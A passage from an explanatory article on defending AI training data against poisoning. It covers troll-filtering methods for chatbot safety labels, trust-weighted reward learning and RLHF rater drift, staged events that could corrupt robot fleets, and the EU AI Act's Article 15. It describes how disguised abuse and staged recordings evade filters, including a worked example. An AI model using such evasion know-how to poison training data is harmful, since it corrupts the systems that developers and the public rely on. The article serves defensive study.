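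A simpler rule worked better overall. It removed every user whose labels differed too often from the model's predictions, then any remaining examples whose labels differed from them. The table compares the classifier's error rates.

| Simulated trolls (half of all users) | No filter | Filter by example | Trust score | Filter by user and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
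| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Submit only disguised abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 30% | 28% |

Removing exactly the trolls' examples would have reduced the error in the basic case to 8%, so the filter's 12% is a good result. The filter found 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was correctly labelled. A chatbot company with millions of ratings can tolerate losing that much good data, but a fleet operator might lose some of its few recordings of an unusual event.

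In the last row of the table, every filter made things worse. These trolls submitted only unsafe text that was hard to recognise, with no swear words, and marked all of it safe. If the model assigns such a text a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, then f is 0.8. The troll's other examples are just as well disguised, so g is also 0.8, and so is the score. The troll therefore looks more trustworthy than the honest person in the earlier example, who scored 0.65.

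Ju and colleagues think part of the problem is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. A filter that checks for agreement can't correct an error that the model also makes. The filter may also have discarded some of the honest users' labels for unsafe text. If 10% of those users' texts were unsafe, as in the whole pool, there were only about ten such labels before filtering.

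The researchers also tried the trust score on 527 messages that real users had sent to BlenderBot 3, and it found trolls better than judging each message alone did. They didn't study repeated rounds of training, in which a model trained on some bad labels helps to filter the next batch.

### Trolls who agree with one another

Ju and colleagues' filter assumes that honest users largely agree and that trolls stand out. A coordinated majority of trolls could set the standard by which the filter judges everyone else, so that honest users stand out instead. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a solution from essay marking, where examiners differ in strictness. Several users rate each text, and a statistical model called latent class analysis estimates how each user tends to rate.

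The model sorts the texts into two groups, A and B, but does not identify which group is safe. It also estimates how often each user labels texts in each group as safe. In Ilagan's illustration, 70% of the texts are in group A. User 1 labels 91% of group A and 14% of group B as safe. User 2 does nearly the reverse, labelling 35% of group A and 73% of group B as safe.

Suppose user 1 calls a new text unsafe and user 2 calls it safe. A simple vote would be tied. The model instead compares how likely this pair of answers is for each group:

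- group A: 0.7 × 0.09 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022
- group B: 0.3 × 0.86 × 0.73 ≈ 0.188

The text is therefore about 90% likely to belong to group B. User 2's answer raised that probability because User 2 is reliably wrong, which makes their answers as informative as those of a user who is reliably right.

The labels alone can't show which of the two users is the troll, because the calculation would be the same if group B were the safe one and user 1 were the troll. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that the larger group is safe, since a decent chatbot should produce safe replies more than half the time.

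Ilagan simulated 50 users, with five of them rating each of 200 texts. When 90% of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, the method still recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always beat a simple vote. It did badly when the trolls labelled at random instead, and was sometimes worse than a vote, because the labels had little consistency for it to use. Ilagan did not run Ju and colleagues' filter for comparison.

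The method also needs five times as many ratings as collecting one per text. It can't use anyone who gives every text the same label, so a crowd of trolls who call everything safe could leave it with too few usable raters. But assigning texts to raters also keeps a troll from building up a good record on easy examples and saving the false labels for one subject, an advantage that Ilagan's experiments didn't test.

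### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Recent work has brought these ideas closer to robots. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply them to comparisons between pairs of attempts at simulated control tasks. Their method learns a reward R for each attempt and a trust value α for each rater k, at the same time:

P(rater k prefers attempt i to attempt j) = σ(α_k · [R_i − R_j])

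As in the formulas for chatbot ratings, σ turns a number into a probability. If the first attempt deserves a reward 2 points higher than the second, a rater with a trust value of 1 should prefer it 88% of the time. A rater with a trust value of 0 is guessing, and one with −1 should prefer it only 12% of the time. Training can therefore accept, ignore or reverse each person's answers. Unlike Ilagan's method, this method doesn't need several people to judge the same attempt.

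The method needs most raters to be reliable. The reward starts at zero and every rater initially counts equally, so the larger side decides which direction the reward takes. If trolls outnumber honest raters, the method could learn the reverse of the intended reward and flip the honest raters' answers. When most raters were reliable, it found the right direction in about 99% of the settings tested. Ilagan's method can work despite a dishonest majority because it relies on the chatbot being decent instead.

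Other researchers have tested trust scores on far more people than SafetyMix had. In Community Notes, users of X rate notes that add context to posts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) replaced the ratings of some of 172,780 active raters with partisan, random or uniformly favourable ones. With 1,000 corrupted raters, an honest rater picked at random scored higher than a corrupted one 96% of the time. This is encouraging, but every rater had at least 50 past ratings, and the corrupted raters weren't coordinating.

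A reviewer's reliability is also less stable than these scores imply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a person's labels may shift with their state while they work, and that the shift can carry through the reward model into later training. A score averaged over a reviewer's whole record would hide a temporary decline, such as during a bad night shift.

Attackers can also adapt as training proceeds. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for models that learn online from such attackers, and applies them to learning a reward from ratings of helpfulness. The reward model in that test is a weighted sum of text features, so the guarantees don't yet cover the much larger models that companies use.

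### Who contributed a robot's recording?

None of these studies used data from a real fleet, so the question is whether a fleet meets the conditions that the methods need.

All the methods that rate people need each contributor to have a lasting identity. A company could keep a track record for each operator, car owner, and rider with an account, but not for a passer-by. What a passer-by does is recorded under the identity of the robot, which was working properly and recorded what someone put in front of it.

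Scoring recordings by robot could even help an attacker. Suppose software finds a staged recording rather implausible and gives it an f of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. The robot's other recordings are ordinary and average 0.95. With α at 0.5, that average raises the staged recording's score to 0.675, so it passes. The company could instead score by place and treat a junction that produces many odd recordings as suspicious. But roadworks and school gates also produce odd recordings, and the fleet needs to learn from those.

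Using several observers doesn't solve this problem either. Ilagan's raters give separate opinions about one text, but if twenty cars record the same staged obstruction, they provide twenty accurate views of it, and their agreement shows only that the obstruction was there. Comparing the recordings can expose a broken camera or an edited file. To detect the staging, the company would need recordings of the same place at other times, or several reviewers to judge whether the scene looks natural.

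A fleet needs an honest majority among the recordings from which it learns each response. Most people on a street aren't trying to corrupt the fleet, but if it has met a certain kind of obstacle only five times and someone staged three of those encounters, most of its recordings of that obstacle are dishonest.

Ilagan's alternative assumption, that most items are good, fits ordinary driving well but fits badly after a company has selected its data. Waymo's Critic looks for poor driving, so most of the recordings it flags may well be bad, and a method that treats the larger group as good would then get every label backwards. The assumption can also fail for robots in training, even without any selection. In the fleet experiments described earlier, the policy for plugging in a phone charger ended one run with a success rate of only 40%. Ilagan notes that his assumption could fail in small batches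 even where it holds in general.

A fleet operator is better placed to meet the remaining condition, which is having a trusted reference. It can use its own expert demonstrations, traffic law, simulators and staff, much as Meta used its crowdworkers. These references work well for catching familiar mistakes but help least in new situations, where the fleet has the most to learn and where disguised abuse got past the filters in SafetyMix.

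### A true recording of a staged event

Fleets can check results with physical measurements, which chatbots mostly lack. A phone can report whether it is charging, and a scale could show that a closed box is missing its manual. Outsiders would find it hard to influence labels based on such measurements. A company could use these labels to correct an operator who marked a failed attempt as a success, or to lower that operator's trust score.

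However, measured outcomes cover only part of what matters. A car that passes too close to a cyclist without hitting anyone does not appear in collision records. Even complete measurements of what happened do not show why it happened.

The people mentioned earlier who step off the kerb at one crossing and then step back might be a group teasing the cars. Braking is the right response every time and the recordings are accurate, so tests for edited files, faulty sensors or wrong labels should not reject them. But a policy trained on enough of these recordings may start to brake for anyone standing near a kerb.

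The remedy is to limit how much each source counts. Meta, as described earlier, caps the share of its training data that can come from any one character. A fleet operator could similarly cap the recordings from one place. If 500 of a week's 600 recordings of hesitating pedestrians came from a single crossing, a limit of 20 per crossing would cut that crossing's share from 83% to 17%. The operator wouldn't have to identify the group or prove that it meant harm. But the fleet would learn more slowly about a crossing where people really do hesitate, and an attacker could get around the cap by moving from place to place, though that takes more effort.

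### Human reviewers or automatic labels

Careful human reviewers can check whether a scene looks arranged, which few automatic labeling systems are designed to do, but they are slow. The 96-robot fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If checking a recording takes 30 seconds, a company would need 12 reviewers working without a break to keep up, or 36 if it wanted three opinions on each recording. Human reviewers could not check the millions of miles a week that Waymo's Critic examines.

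Adding reviewers protects against carelessness more than against deception. If three reviewers each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three see the same closed box with a missing charger and can't tell it's missing, they will all be wrong.

Automatic labels are cheap and consistent, and they can be good enough even when they are often wrong. The reward model behind BlenderBot 3x disagreed with the crowdworkers on about one reply in eight, even when the crowdworkers were unanimous, and the chatbot still improved. Scattered errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but an attacker wants errors that all push training in the same direction. If an automatic labeler has a weakness, it will make the same mistake each time someone exploits it.

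Automatic filters also work poorly when staged events are rare. Suppose 100 of a million recordings are staged, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 staged recordings and about 10,000 genuine ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove only about 1% of the data, but probably also many of the unusual events that the fleet most needs. At a minute each, reviewers could check the flagged recordings in about 170 hours, which is affordable for a large company. Checking 300 random recordings would take only five hours, but would have about a 3% chance of finding any staged ones.

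It makes sense for software to label everything and for people to check what it flags, along with the approved examples that would change the policy most. Meta did something similar when it used about 23,000 crowdworker ratings to train a model that could label millions of replies. This approach doesn't help with staged events that look normal to both the software and the reviewer, so for those a company has to rely on caps and on testing the finished policy.

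### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

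The rule on feedback loops concerns a system's effect on its own data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses such loops as a natural cause of shifting data, separately from attacks. For example, a fleet might wrongly learn to avoid a street and then collect no recordings that could correct the mistake. The rule on poisoning would more plausibly cover people who stage events. Neither rule specifies a filter or how many reviewers are enough.

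Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in Section B of Annex I and exempts high-risk AI in products under those laws from most of its requirements. The 2026 amendment keeps this arrangement and states that the laws for each sector will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so a version of Article 15 should eventually apply to cars through vehicle law.

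The amendment also moves machinery into Section B, which will affect many robots. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also postponed the obligations for the systems that Article 15 covers directly. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A chatbot made for casual conversation, like Tay, would probably not count as high-risk.
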